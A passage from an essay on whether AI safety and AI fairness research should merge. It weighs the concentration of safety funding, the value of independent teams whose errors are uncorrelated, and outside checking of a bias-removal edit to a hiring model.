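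Unequal funding is a harder problem. Coefficient Giving, which dominates private safety funding, supported both of those studies, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported *Aligning AI Teams*. Nothing suggests that the funders influenced the findings. But a safety funder seems more likely to pay for editing a hiring model than for a campaign to stop employers using one. In a merged field, people who wanted such a campaign could have to apply to the same few funders as everyone else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise the possibility of "funding-neutral spaces" for joint work but don't say who would pay for them.

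Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose two teams each miss a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they have learned the same methods and always overlook the same things, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second team adds nothing. Real teams would fall in between, but a merger would probably push them towards 30%. Open conflict can also be useful, because a hostile reader looks for assumptions that a colleague might share.

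Joint projects carry less of this risk than a merger if someone outside them checks the results. For example, Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only for race and gender bias. A separate team could test it on the disabled candidates in the study by Wang and colleagues to see whether removing one bias leaves another in place.
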